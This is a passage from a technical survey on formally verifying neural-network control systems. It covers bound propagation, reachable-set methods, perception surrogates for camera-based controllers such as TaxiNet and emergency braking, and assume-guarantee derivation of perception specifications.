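A neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then applies an activation function such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose z is known to lie between a and b. If a is at least 0, the neuron passes z through, and if b is at most 0, its output is 0. In both cases the output is an exact linear function of z. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, for which a is negative and b is positive. Linear bound propagation encloses their output between two straight lines:

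s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any slope s from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, which bends below it. The lower line passes through the origin and stays below the graph for any s in that range.

Here is a network with two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output

u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

It computes u = −0.5x for every x, though a verification program sees only the neurons and weights. For x between 1 and 2, both neurons are stable and the program recovers −0.5x exactly. For x between −1 and 3, both are unstable. The upper lines are then 0.75x + 0.75 for h₁ and 0.75 − 0.25x for h₂. To get an upper bound on u, the program combines the upper line for h₂ with the lower line for h₁, because h₁ has a negative weight. For the lower bound it does the opposite. With slopes of 0.75 for h₁ and 0.25 for h₂, the result is

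−0.5x − 0.375 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.375.

In a larger network, the program repeats this substitution layer by layer until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the input. It can also adjust the slopes to tighten the result. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which run quickly on graphics processors.

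### How a safe system raises an alarm

Suppose this network drives a vehicle towards a wall. The state x is the distance to the wall in metres, each step changes it to x + u, and a negative x means a crash. Since u = −0.5x, the vehicle halves its distance at every step and never reaches the wall.

The vehicle starts between 1 and 2 m away. A simple program might first bound the command, which gives −1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5, and then add the two ranges. This puts the next x between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, but the true range is 0.5 to 1. The vehicle could reach 0 only if it received the command −1 at 1 m, and the network gives that command only at 2 m. Everett and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of bounding the control separately, since a real controller would not apply both extremes at every state.

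The error grows with each step:

| Step | True range of x | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.13 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 to 0.13 | −2.44 to 2.63 |

The true width halves at each step, while the computed width grows by 50%. At step 2, the program raises an alarm about a crash that cannot happen. After ten steps, the true range is about a millimetre wide and the computed one is almost 58 m.

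### Keeping state and control linked

Adding x to the linear bounds on u before computing any numbers fixes this example, because x + u becomes 0.5x, whose range is exactly 0.5 to 1. The method still helps when the neurons are unstable. For x between −1 and 3, it puts the next x between −0.875 and 1.875, while the true range is −0.5 to 1.5. Bounding x and u separately would give −2.5 to 3.5, even with the exact range of u.

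A zonotope stores the same link in the description of the set. It consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1. Here the starting set is x = 1.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is such a factor. The command is u = −0.75 − 0.25ε, with the same ε, so the sum is 0.75 + 0.25ε, which again runs from 0.5 to 1. An unstable ReLU neuron adds a new factor to cover its error:

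ReLU(z) = [b/(b − a)]·z + c + c·ε′, with c = −ab/(2(b − a)).

This places the output between the earlier upper line and a parallel line through the origin. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) use such named factors to track dependencies between the network and the physical system.

Networks and physics bend sets into curved shapes, which zonotopes can only approximate because their sides are flat. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, in which factors can be squared or multiplied together, and approximate each neuron by a parabola. For a ReLU neuron with z between −1 and 1, the parabola 0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.25 leaves an error band 0.25 wide, half the width of the band between the two parallel lines. On a benchmark in which a simple car must drive to a goal, their program took 3 seconds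 and an older version of JuliaReach took 93. That version lost dependencies when it converted one kind of set into another, but its time came from an earlier publication, so different hardware may explain part of the gap.

The equations of motion cause a similar problem because they contain sines, cosines and products. A Taylor model replaces such a function with a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. For example, θ − θ³/6 is within 0.00026 of sin θ for angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians. The polynomial is written in terms of the starting state, so it keeps track of how quantities are related over many steps. The error interval does not, and Kochdumper and colleagues found that it grows rapidly in tools that use Taylor models for the network as well as the equations of motion.

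Taylor polynomials also work badly on wide sets, since they are built around a single point. Xie and Alanwar give the example of the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function whose values lie between 0 and 1. On inputs from −4 to 4, its Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46. Raising the degree increases the error, because the series converges only for inputs between −π and π. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which is fitted to the whole interval, is wrong by at most 0.00044.

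### Splitting the set

Smaller sets lose less precision. If the program cuts the starting range of 1 to 2 m into ten pieces and processes each one separately, even the simple method gives a next range of 0.45 to 1.05, close to the true 0.5 to 1. But each piece still grows by half at every step, and after six steps it is wider than the whole starting range. Splitting also takes much more computation when the state has many coordinates, because ten pieces per coordinate make 10,000 boxes for a state of four numbers and a trillion for a state of twelve.

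A well-placed cut can remove an error completely. In the two-neuron network, cutting the range −1 to 3 at zero makes both neurons stable on each side, so the bounds become exact. Programs therefore try to choose where to cut instead of dividing the range evenly. Everett and colleagues combined linear bounds with splitting and reported reachable sets that had one fifth of the previous best method's excess and took 1/150 of the time to compute.

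*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, presents a branch-and-bound program called CLIPPER. It encloses each nonlinear term in the physics between two linear functions, so that the network and physics form a single chain of linear bounds. If the bounds prove the requirement for some part of the problem, CLIPPER sets that part aside. Otherwise it searches for an actual run that violates the requirement, and if it finds none, it splits the part in two and tries again. It can split the range of a state coordinate or split an unstable neuron into its on and off cases, and it picks the split that it estimates will tighten the bounds most. If every part passes, the requirement holds for the whole set.

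CLIPPER can also cut the state at a later step, which splitting the starting set doesn't allow. On two benchmarks, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting set into the same number of pieces. The program never selected a neuron to split in its main tests, because most of the error came from the physics. In the car benchmark, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass.

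The times below are in seconds. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are older programs that encode the network and physics as one large optimisation problem. CORA, Althoff's tool, uses polynomial zonotopes.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Car driving to a goal | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
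| Rotating rigid body | 3.5 | not supported | not supported | no proof |

Akinwande and colleagues report that eight of their twelve test requirements hold, and that CLIPPER proved six of those eight. CORA did better on the car because CLIPPER stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, which fits poorly when the set rotates.

### Unrolling several steps

Suppose the physics rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting set is an upright square with sides of length 1. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. If the program keeps only the box, it must rotate the whole box at the next step, including the corners that lie outside the true set. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has sides of length 16.

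Unrolling avoids this by treating several steps as one calculation. Two steps together make a turn of 90 degrees, which maps the square onto itself, so the box after two steps is exact. For a neural controller, the program chains copies of the network and the physics together and bounds the last state in terms of the first. It still needs a rough range for every state in between, because the straight lines around each neuron depend on a and b. CLIPPER gets these ranges from an ordinary step-by-step pass and unrolls the loop only where that pass fails to prove the requirement.

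The amount of computation grows with each extra copy, so *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. For the car benchmark, it covers the first 47 steps in four blocks of ten and one of seven, and passes only a box from each block to the next.

### Working backward from the unsafe set

Backward analysis starts with the unsafe states and computes which states could lead to them. If none of those is an allowed starting state, the system is safe. In the wall example, the simple forward method gives a range of 0 to 1.5 m after one step and raises a false alarm after the next. Working backward, we find that a vehicle that halves its distance x can reach a negative x only from a negative x. The range of 0 to 1.5 m contains no negative values, so the second step is safe too.

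Backward analysis suits obstacle avoidance. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, forward analysis can fail because a single box around all the robot's possible positions can include the obstacle. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) proved that a simplified ground robot avoids collisions in a case where forward analysis failed.

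A network is hard to run in reverse because many inputs can produce the same output. A ReLU neuron, for example, gives 0 for every negative input. The usual solution is to choose a region that contains every state from which the next state could be unsafe, bound the network's outputs over that region, and use those bounds to limit the range of each coordinate for those states. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) used this method to prove the safety of a system with six state variables.

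At first, the region may have to be the whole operating range, which makes the bounds loose. FABRIC therefore repeats the calculation, using the box from each round as the region for the next, until a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1% or ten rounds have passed. For the rotating body, the final box was over 2,900 times smaller than an earlier tool's and took less time to compute.

When the system must reach a goal, the backward set must contain only states that reach it under every possible disturbance. An over-approximation would be unsound because its extra states might miss the goal. FABRIC samples points to propose a box of states, then uses forward analysis to prove that every state in the box reaches the goal.

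The full method runs forward from the starts and backward from the target, and compares the two sets where they meet. To avoid unsafe states, the forward sets must miss the unsafe region at every step, and the last of them must also miss all the backward sets. To reach a goal, the last forward set must lie entirely inside the backward one. Akinwande and colleagues give these times in seconds for the largest network in each benchmark:

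| Benchmark | Forward only, both requirements | FABRIC, reach the goal | FABRIC, avoid unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Car driving to a goal | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Rotating rigid body | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

For the car, the two FABRIC runs together took 794 seconds, so FABRIC saved time even when both requirements had to be checked. On the other two problems, forward analysis alone was faster overall.

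### "Verified", "falsified" and "unknown"

A "verified" verdict applies only to the model and the length of time that the tool analysed. The cruise-control proof, for example, covers five seconds. The choice of model can change the answer, even when the models differ only in how time advances. In one benchmark, a network has to keep a pendulum's angle within a given range. CORA proved this for the pendulum's continuous motion in the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of these tools (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett tested the same requirement on a version that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, where it fails. Xie and Alanwar explain how to extend a proof for a model with time steps to continuous motion, by adding a set at each step that covers the difference between the two.

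Before attempting a proof, CORA runs simulations to look for a failing run. If it finds one, it confirms the run with reachability analysis before returning "falsified", because ordinary simulations contain small numerical errors.

A tool returns "unknown" when the computed set touches the unsafe region or grows too large to be useful, and the tool has found no failing run. Xie and Alanwar write that this verdict "carries no information", because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose bounds. The simple method would return "unknown" for the vehicle that halves its distance to the wall. An engineer can try more splitting, a better type of set or a longer unrolling, but cannot tell beforehand whether any of these will produce a proof.

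One benchmark whose safety remains unknown has a small spacecraft approaching another under a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. In Sasaki and colleagues' report, CORA's simulated runs look stable but its computed reachable set grows uncontrollably, and CLIPPER found no proof either. At the worst corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so overestimating the speed by less than a centimetre per second is enough to make the limit appear violated.

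## Including the camera in the proof

The cruise control in the last section reads distance and speed as numbers. A camera-based network receives pixels, so a proof has to cover every image the camera could deliver in each state. If a stopped car is 20 m ahead, the proof has to cover every make and colour of car under every kind of sky. No formula describes this set of images, and without one a program cannot bound the network's commands or compute the next set of states.

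Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, explain how to get round this by changing the claim. Nobody can define all images of a car 5 m ahead, but it is easy to define all images that one particular program can draw of a car 5 m ahead. A program that stands in for the camera in this way is a perception surrogate. With P for the camera, C for the network and controller, and f for the physics, the real loop and its replacement are

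real: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(P(sₜ, eₜ)))

surrogate: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(g(sₜ, zₜ))).

Here s is the state and e is everything else that affects the picture, such as the weather. The surrogate g replaces e with z, a short list of numbers called latents, each with a fixed range. Together, g and C take the state and the latents and return a command, so the system can be treated as one that reads its state directly. Bound propagation and the other methods of the last section apply to it. For the small TaxiNet network, the number of inputs falls from 128 pixels to four numbers, two for the state and two latents.

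The proof usually lets the latents take any values in their ranges at every step. If a latent is the height of the sun, the sun may jump from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. Such jumps are unrealistic, but a proof that allows them still covers every run in which the sun doesn't move. It also covers long series of similar errors, provided the surrogate can generate the images that cause them.

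A surrogate must vary enough to resemble a real camera but be simple enough to analyse. Researchers have balanced these requirements in several ways.

### Computing the image from geometry

If engineers know the shape of everything in view, they can calculate the picture. An early example, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), computed lidar readings from a robot's position among known objects. In *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), Santa Cruz and Shoukry computed the images from a camera on an aircraft approaching a runway. They argue that learned surrogates have no guarantee of accuracy, since their makers can only test them on samples.

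Santa Cruz and Shoukry model the runway as two lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long, in a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels. A pixel is on if a runway line crosses one of its four sides. Testing whether two lines cross requires comparing the signs of a few sums, which a ReLU network can do exactly because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Perspective is harder because it involves dividing by distance. They avoid this division by describing the aircraft's state in terms of where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image.

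The resulting neural network has weights set by hand and uses 68 neurons per pixel for each line. It reproduces an ideal pinhole camera exactly. Checking it together with the controller took an average of 76 seconds for each small region of states. But the image contains only two lines, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry say that their model cannot include image noise and that more pixels make the method slower.

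Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, allow several objects to move separately. For a two-link arm, one of their test systems, they separate the image into the background and the two links, work out how each link rotates and shifts as the joint angles change, and bound the colour of every pixel for each link. They then layer the links back over the background. The bounds are sound and work for colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding one such image took between 4 and 26 seconds, depending on the system. The computed sets of states stayed useful for several steps. The method needs a scene that divides cleanly into objects with known motions, so it is better suited to simulated scenes than to real streets.

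Software can turn photographs of a real place into a Gaussian splat scene, a cloud of soft coloured blobs that looks like the place from any angle. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute a darkest and a brightest value for every pixel over a whole range of camera positions and rotations. Depth makes this difficult, because a renderer blends the blobs from front to back, and their order is uncertain when the camera's position is. Allowing every order can push a pixel's upper bound to white. Li and colleagues instead check, for each pair of blobs, whether one could hide the other, and their program handles scenes of up to 750,000 blobs. It produces bounds on images, so proving something about a vehicle still requires carrying those bounds through the network and the physics.

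### A learned image generator for TaxiNet

A surrogate can also learn to generate images from examples. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. Their generator takes the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error, plus two latent variables, and produces the picture the wing camera would take.

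The training set contained 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, all from one 200 m stretch of runway. The researchers shrank each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels, the input size of TinyTaxiNet. They intended the latent variables to capture what changes as the aircraft rolls forward, mainly whether a centreline dash is in view.

The first generator drew good images, but most verification tools could not handle its design. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a plain network with four layers of 256 neurons to copy it. When they trained the plain network as a GAN instead, it drew only the gaps between the dashes. They also cut the range of the latents from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced strange marks near the ends of the range.

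The proof divides the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, bounds the steering angle in each, and works out which cells the aircraft could enter next. It shows that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 m of the centreline, from almost any position with a fairly small heading error. The analysis was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

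To test how well the generator covers real images, the researchers used a verification tool to find the true minimum distance between each training image and any image the generator could draw. They measured distance between lists of pixel values, with turning one pixel from white to black counting as 1. The worst match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. This check exposes a generator that misses part of the runway, but it does not extend the proof to the training images, because the generator's four inputs can produce only a four-dimensional surface in a space of 128 pixel values, and a real frame will almost always lie slightly off it.

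Katz and colleagues also leave larger differences, such as other weather and times of day, to future work. These were among the conditions that made the original TaxiNet fail in the VerifAI study.

### The emergency braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues applied the same idea to a harder problem that has since become a standard test, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle ahead. The state consists of the distance d (0 to 60 m) and the speed v (0 to 30 m/s). A network reads a 32 × 32 grey image from the driving simulator CARLA, estimates the distance and sets the brake 20 times a second. The researchers divided the states into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and asked whether the car always stops in time for each cell.

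The surrogate is a GAN that takes the distance and four latents as input. During training, the latents came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. Four latents drawn from the training distribution would all fall in that range about four times in a billion. The images in the proof therefore probably differ very little at any given distance.

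Even so, the method of Katz and colleagues fails completely here because of rounding. The cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed covers distances of 59.4 to 60 m and speeds of at most 0.3 m/s. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a car in this cell moves at most 1.5 cm. If it starts at the near edge, it ends just inside the next cell, and the method counts that whole cell as reachable. The error repeats at each step until the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the car would stop within 3 cm.

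Cai and colleagues reduced the rounding by unrolling several steps of the loop at once. They verified no cells with one step at a time, 384 with two steps, and 2,669 with three. Simulations showed that another 3,463 cells were unsafe. The remaining 3,868 were neither verified nor shown to be unsafe, and unrolling more steps was too slow.

Slower control was easier to verify. When the network set the brake 10 times a second instead of 20, simulations found 58 more unsafe cells, but the share of open cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4%. The car moves further in each step, so the computation rounds less often. The researchers also tested a larger network on colour images at this slower rate. That network uses attention, which lets it relate distant parts of an image. After about 3,600 hours of computing, 7.8% of the cells remained open.

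### One image for each state

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that latents do more harm than good. A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody knows how wide their ranges should be, and wide ranges add images that no camera would produce. Their surrogate, a deterministic world model, has no latents and generates exactly one 96 × 96 greyscale image for each state.

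They trained it to be accurate where accuracy affects control. They covered small patches of an image in turn and measured how much the controller's command changed, then gave the pixels that mattered more weight. A second term in the training penalised differences in the command itself:

loss = weighted pixel error + λ · (command for drawn image − command for real image)².

With λ = 0.1, the second term cut the average command error on one test problem from 0.249 to 0.020 and barely affected the picture. At λ = 100, the model was fitting the controller instead of the camera, and the pictures became much worse while the commands hardly improved further.

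The comparison with a GAN covered a braking car and three small control problems from a standard collection. For each box of starting states, the researchers computed the lowest and highest possible robustness values and measured the gap between them. The gap was 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the deterministic model, and the largest reduction, from 0.963 to 0.014, was on the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The deterministic model's images were also closer to the real ones. On the braking car, however, its runs differed from runs with the real images by 4.45% of the range of states, only slightly less than the GAN's 5.26%.

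Bounding the images and the network caused most of the remaining looseness, 67% to 78% on average across the four problems. Geng and colleagues therefore split each box where the cut most separates the controller's later commands. The cart's speed, for example, does not appear in the current image, but it affects the cart's position in later ones. A rule based only on the current command never split on speed and left 86% of the pole-balancing states undecided, compared with 8% for the new rule. With a limit of 800 seconds, 56% of the braking car's states were still undecided.

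Part of the gain in precision comes from proving less, because a surrogate without latents generates only one picture for each state. In a simple game, the picture depends only on the state, so nothing is lost. On a road, two pictures taken at the same distance and speed can differ completely, and the proof covers at most one of them. Geng and colleagues say their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

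### Latents with a physical meaning

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett keep the latents but tie each one to a measurable quantity. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the altitude of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof over that range covers.

The model first draws the scene from the state, starting with a coarse 4 × 4 grid and doubling the resolution three times. The latent z enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each layer h of the picture:

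h becomes (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

with γ and β linear in z apart from a constant. So the state decides where things are, and the sun decides how bright and what colour they look. This design suits changes in overall light better than it suits a shadow that moves across the road, which was one of TaxiNet's difficulties. Weather, the look of the stopped car and the rest of the town have no latent, so the proof does not let them vary.

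The researchers recorded 13,056 training frames from 240 simulated approaches in one CARLA town, with the sun fixed during each approach. The model has 28,591 parameters and takes about 30 seconds to train. It learns from the images alone, without adjustment for the controller or the verifier.

They then compared surrogates on frames not used to train the new models. The first score below is the root-mean-square pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The second is structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images.

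| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
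| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The GANs got the average brightness of the road scene about right but lost its structure. The braking comparison is somewhat biased towards the world models, because the GANs may have learned from different scenes (Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images) and the colour world model received the correct sun altitude for each test frame. The taxiing comparison is biased towards the simplified GAN, which was copied from one that had trained on the test frames, but the world models still beat it. An error of 0.118 is far from perfect, at about an eighth of the range from black to white.

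### The 10,000 cells

Akinwande and colleagues first returned to the grey benchmark and its original GAN. For each cell, their program runs 5,000 random simulations and some targeted ones. If any run ends in a collision, the cell counts as falsified. Otherwise, the program computes the reachable states forward. It cuts the cell into smaller pieces (up to 36 for most cells and 144 for three) if the bounds are too loose, and tries unrolling. As a last resort, it works backward from the collision to show that the states computed so far can no longer lead to it. The runs last up to 11.9 seconds, long enough for the car to stop from 30 m/s without braking, because the model slows the car at 2.53 m/s² when the brake is off.

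| Surrogate | Method | Verified | Falsified | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Unrolling three steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The two methods ran on different hardware, so their GPU-hours are only roughly comparable.

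The combined procedure decided every cell of the grey benchmark. Backward analysis verified 3,774 cells, plain forward analysis 2,208, and tighter bounds with splitting 551. Unrolling, the main tool of the earlier work, verified only three more. The procedure spent less than 10 GPU-hours on the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already verified, and nearly all the remaining time on the cells they had left undecided.

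On colour images, 1,825 cells remained open. The program had tried and failed on three of them and had not yet analysed the other 1,822. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the job would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in all, if the last cells are as slow as they were on the grey benchmark. They describe the colour version as previously unsolved, which is true at 20 brake commands a second, because the earlier colour results were for 10 a second.

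The complete result is for the GAN that renders the road poorly and with little variation, while the result for the more faithful surrogate, in which the light can change, is incomplete.

### The cost of attention

For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the network released with the benchmark, because it uses attention, for which verification tools still lack efficient bounds. They used a convolutional network instead, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of an image. They had to replace the surrogate too, because the verification problem with the original colour GAN did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor.

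One experiment tested how much harder attention makes verification. Verification ran for about 10 GPU-hours on each of three perception networks, using the same colour world model and starting with the same block of cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
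| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

At similar size and accuracy, using attention halved the number of verified cells. The large attention network was by far the hardest to verify, but it made less than half the error of the others. An engineer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may therefore get a less accurate one.

### What a falsified cell means

A falsified cell contains at least one starting state from which the car hits the obstacle in a simulation where the surrogate draws the images. The program repeats each such run in more precise arithmetic before accepting it. Other states in the same cell may be safe, but the program marks the whole cell as unsafe so that the verified region contains no doubtful states.

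Most of the 3,464 falsified cells would fail even with perfect perception. With the brake fully on, the car slows at 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 m/s², so from 30 m/s it needs about 57 m to stop. If it starts at that speed only 40 m away, it will crash whatever the network outputs. By this calculation, about 3,300 cells contain at least one state from which a crash is unavoidable. That leaves only about 150 falsified cells attributable to the network and its controller.

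By the same arithmetic, about 3,800 of the 10,000 cells are trivial to verify, because the car stops in time without braking and no error by the network could cause a collision. The earlier method verified only 2,669 cells in total, so it left at least a thousand of these trivial cells open. The network's output affects the result in roughly 2,900 cells, and the combined procedure verified about 95% of them. These cells are the region of uncertainty that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia proposed to isolate before searching for perception errors.

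On colour images, a falsified cell may also depend on lighting that does not occur on real roads, because the model allows the sun to move at every step. The failing run is then possible in the surrogate system but may be impossible in the real one.

### Images the surrogate cannot draw

If a cell is verified, the car stops for every starting state in the cell and every sequence of images the surrogate can generate. If the camera delivers an image the surrogate can't generate, the theorem doesn't apply to that run, even if the image closely resembles one it can generate, because a network may respond quite differently to two images that look alike. The fidelity scores don't extend the guarantee to these images, because they are averages over test frames and a safety proof has to hold for the worst frame.

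One possible repair is to prove the requirement for every image within some distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their generator with such noise. But the distance would have to be at least as large as the surrogate's worst error, and a wider set of images gives looser bounds. Cai and colleagues expect that more latents, wider ranges, sharper images and extra state variables would each require faster methods than they have.

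Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested it only on simulated frames, and they plan to try real camera data next. They check for discrepancies but do not claim that their bounds hold under the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. They have not yet worked out why unrolling, which helped so much in the earlier study, decided only three cells in theirs.

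## Deriving what perception must guarantee from the system requirement

Every proof in the last section needed a stand-in for the camera. The research groups of Corina Păsăreanu, at NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, and Sayan Mitra, at the University of Illinois, leave the camera and the network out of the calculation. The controller is ordinary software and the vehicle follows known physics, so a program can analyse them to work out which perception errors they can tolerate. This gives the network a specification stated in positions and angles instead of pixels.

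A specification derived from the system requirement can be much easier to meet than perfect accuracy. A 2018 white paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues considers a network that reads traffic lights. The network must never confuse red with green, but reporting green as yellow may be tolerable, because the car still breaks no traffic rule. The specification also applies to networks of any size and to any weather, because the analysis starts by assuming that perception could report anything. Engineers can write it before they train a network and keep it when they retrain.

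### The assume-guarantee rule

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into parts, proves something about each part under an assumption about the others, and combines the results. Let M₁ be the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, M₂ the sensor and the network, and P the system-level requirement. M₁ and M₂ interact only through the true state, which the sensor observes, and the estimate, which the controller receives. For an assumption A about the estimates, the rule is:

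if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

An engineer could choose perfect accuracy as A, but no real network would satisfy it. The weakest assumption, A_w, is the least restrictive choice. For every possible perception system N,

M₁ combined with N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A_w.

A network that satisfies A_w is therefore safe in this loop, and one that violates it can cause an unsafe run.

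In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe the same idea as a weakest precondition, the largest set of inputs for which the controller is certain to keep the system safe. They point out that it lets one team develop the perception component and another the controller. If the controller changes, the evidence about perception still applies, provided the new controller tolerates every report that the old one did. They add that the idea still needs testing on difficult real systems.

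### Seven tolerable reports out of nine

Suppose a vehicle on a narrow road can be on the left, in the centre or on the right. The network reports one of these positions, and the controller moves the vehicle one position away from the reported side. If the report is "centre", the vehicle stays where it is. The requirement is that the vehicle never leaves the road.

| True position | Report "left" | Report "centre" | Report "right" |
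|---|---|---|---|
| Left | moves to centre | stays on the left | leaves the road |
| Centre | moves to the right | stays in the centre | moves to the left |
| Right | leaves the road | stays on the right | moves to centre |

Only two pairs of actual and reported position are dangerous, those where the vehicle is on the left and the network reports "right", or the reverse. The specification allows the other seven pairs, whereas requiring perfect accuracy would allow only the three where the report is correct. A network that always reports "centre" is often wrong but never causes an accident. Errors that confuse left with right can still send the vehicle off the road, even if the network is 99% accurate.

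### How the algorithm finds the forbidden reports

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest assumption automatically. They model the controller and the vehicle as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an event such as a report or a command. They first check that the system is safe with perfect perception, because if it isn't, no specification for the network could make it safe.

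The algorithm then combines M₁ with the negation of the requirement. This adds an error state, which the system enters when the vehicle leaves the road. The algorithm also hides events that don't pass between the two halves, such as steering commands, and keeps the true positions and the reports.

Next, the algorithm propagates errors backward. If the vehicle is on the left and the network reports "right", the controller steers left and the vehicle leaves the road. Perception cannot prevent this after the report, so the algorithm moves the error back to the report itself. It also moves errors back across every hidden event and every update of the true position, because the network cannot prevent these. It stops at reports, since a different report would have led to a different state.

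The next step, determinisation, deals with event sequences that could leave the system in several different states. The algorithm merges those states into one and treats the merged state as an error if any of them is the error state. A sequence is therefore safe only if every system execution that could produce it is safe.

The algorithm then adds arrows for sequences that M₁ can never produce and sends them to a state without restrictions, so that the assumption doesn't forbid anything unnecessarily. Finally, it deletes the error state and every arrow into it. The sequences that remain make up A_w. On the narrow road, the deleted arrows are those for the two dangerous reports.

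A second algorithm turns the result into local specifications, one for each true state, such as "if the vehicle is on the left, report left or centre". An engineer can check these on single labelled images rather than sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that meets all the local specifications also satisfies A_w.

### The errors TaxiNet can afford

In the application of this method to TaxiNet, the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and never turn more than 35° away from it. The 8 m limit is much looser than the 1.5 m limit in the VerifAI study. In the coarsest version of the model, the aircraft is in the left, middle or right third of the taxiway and points left, roughly straight or right, so the network can report nine combinations of position and heading.

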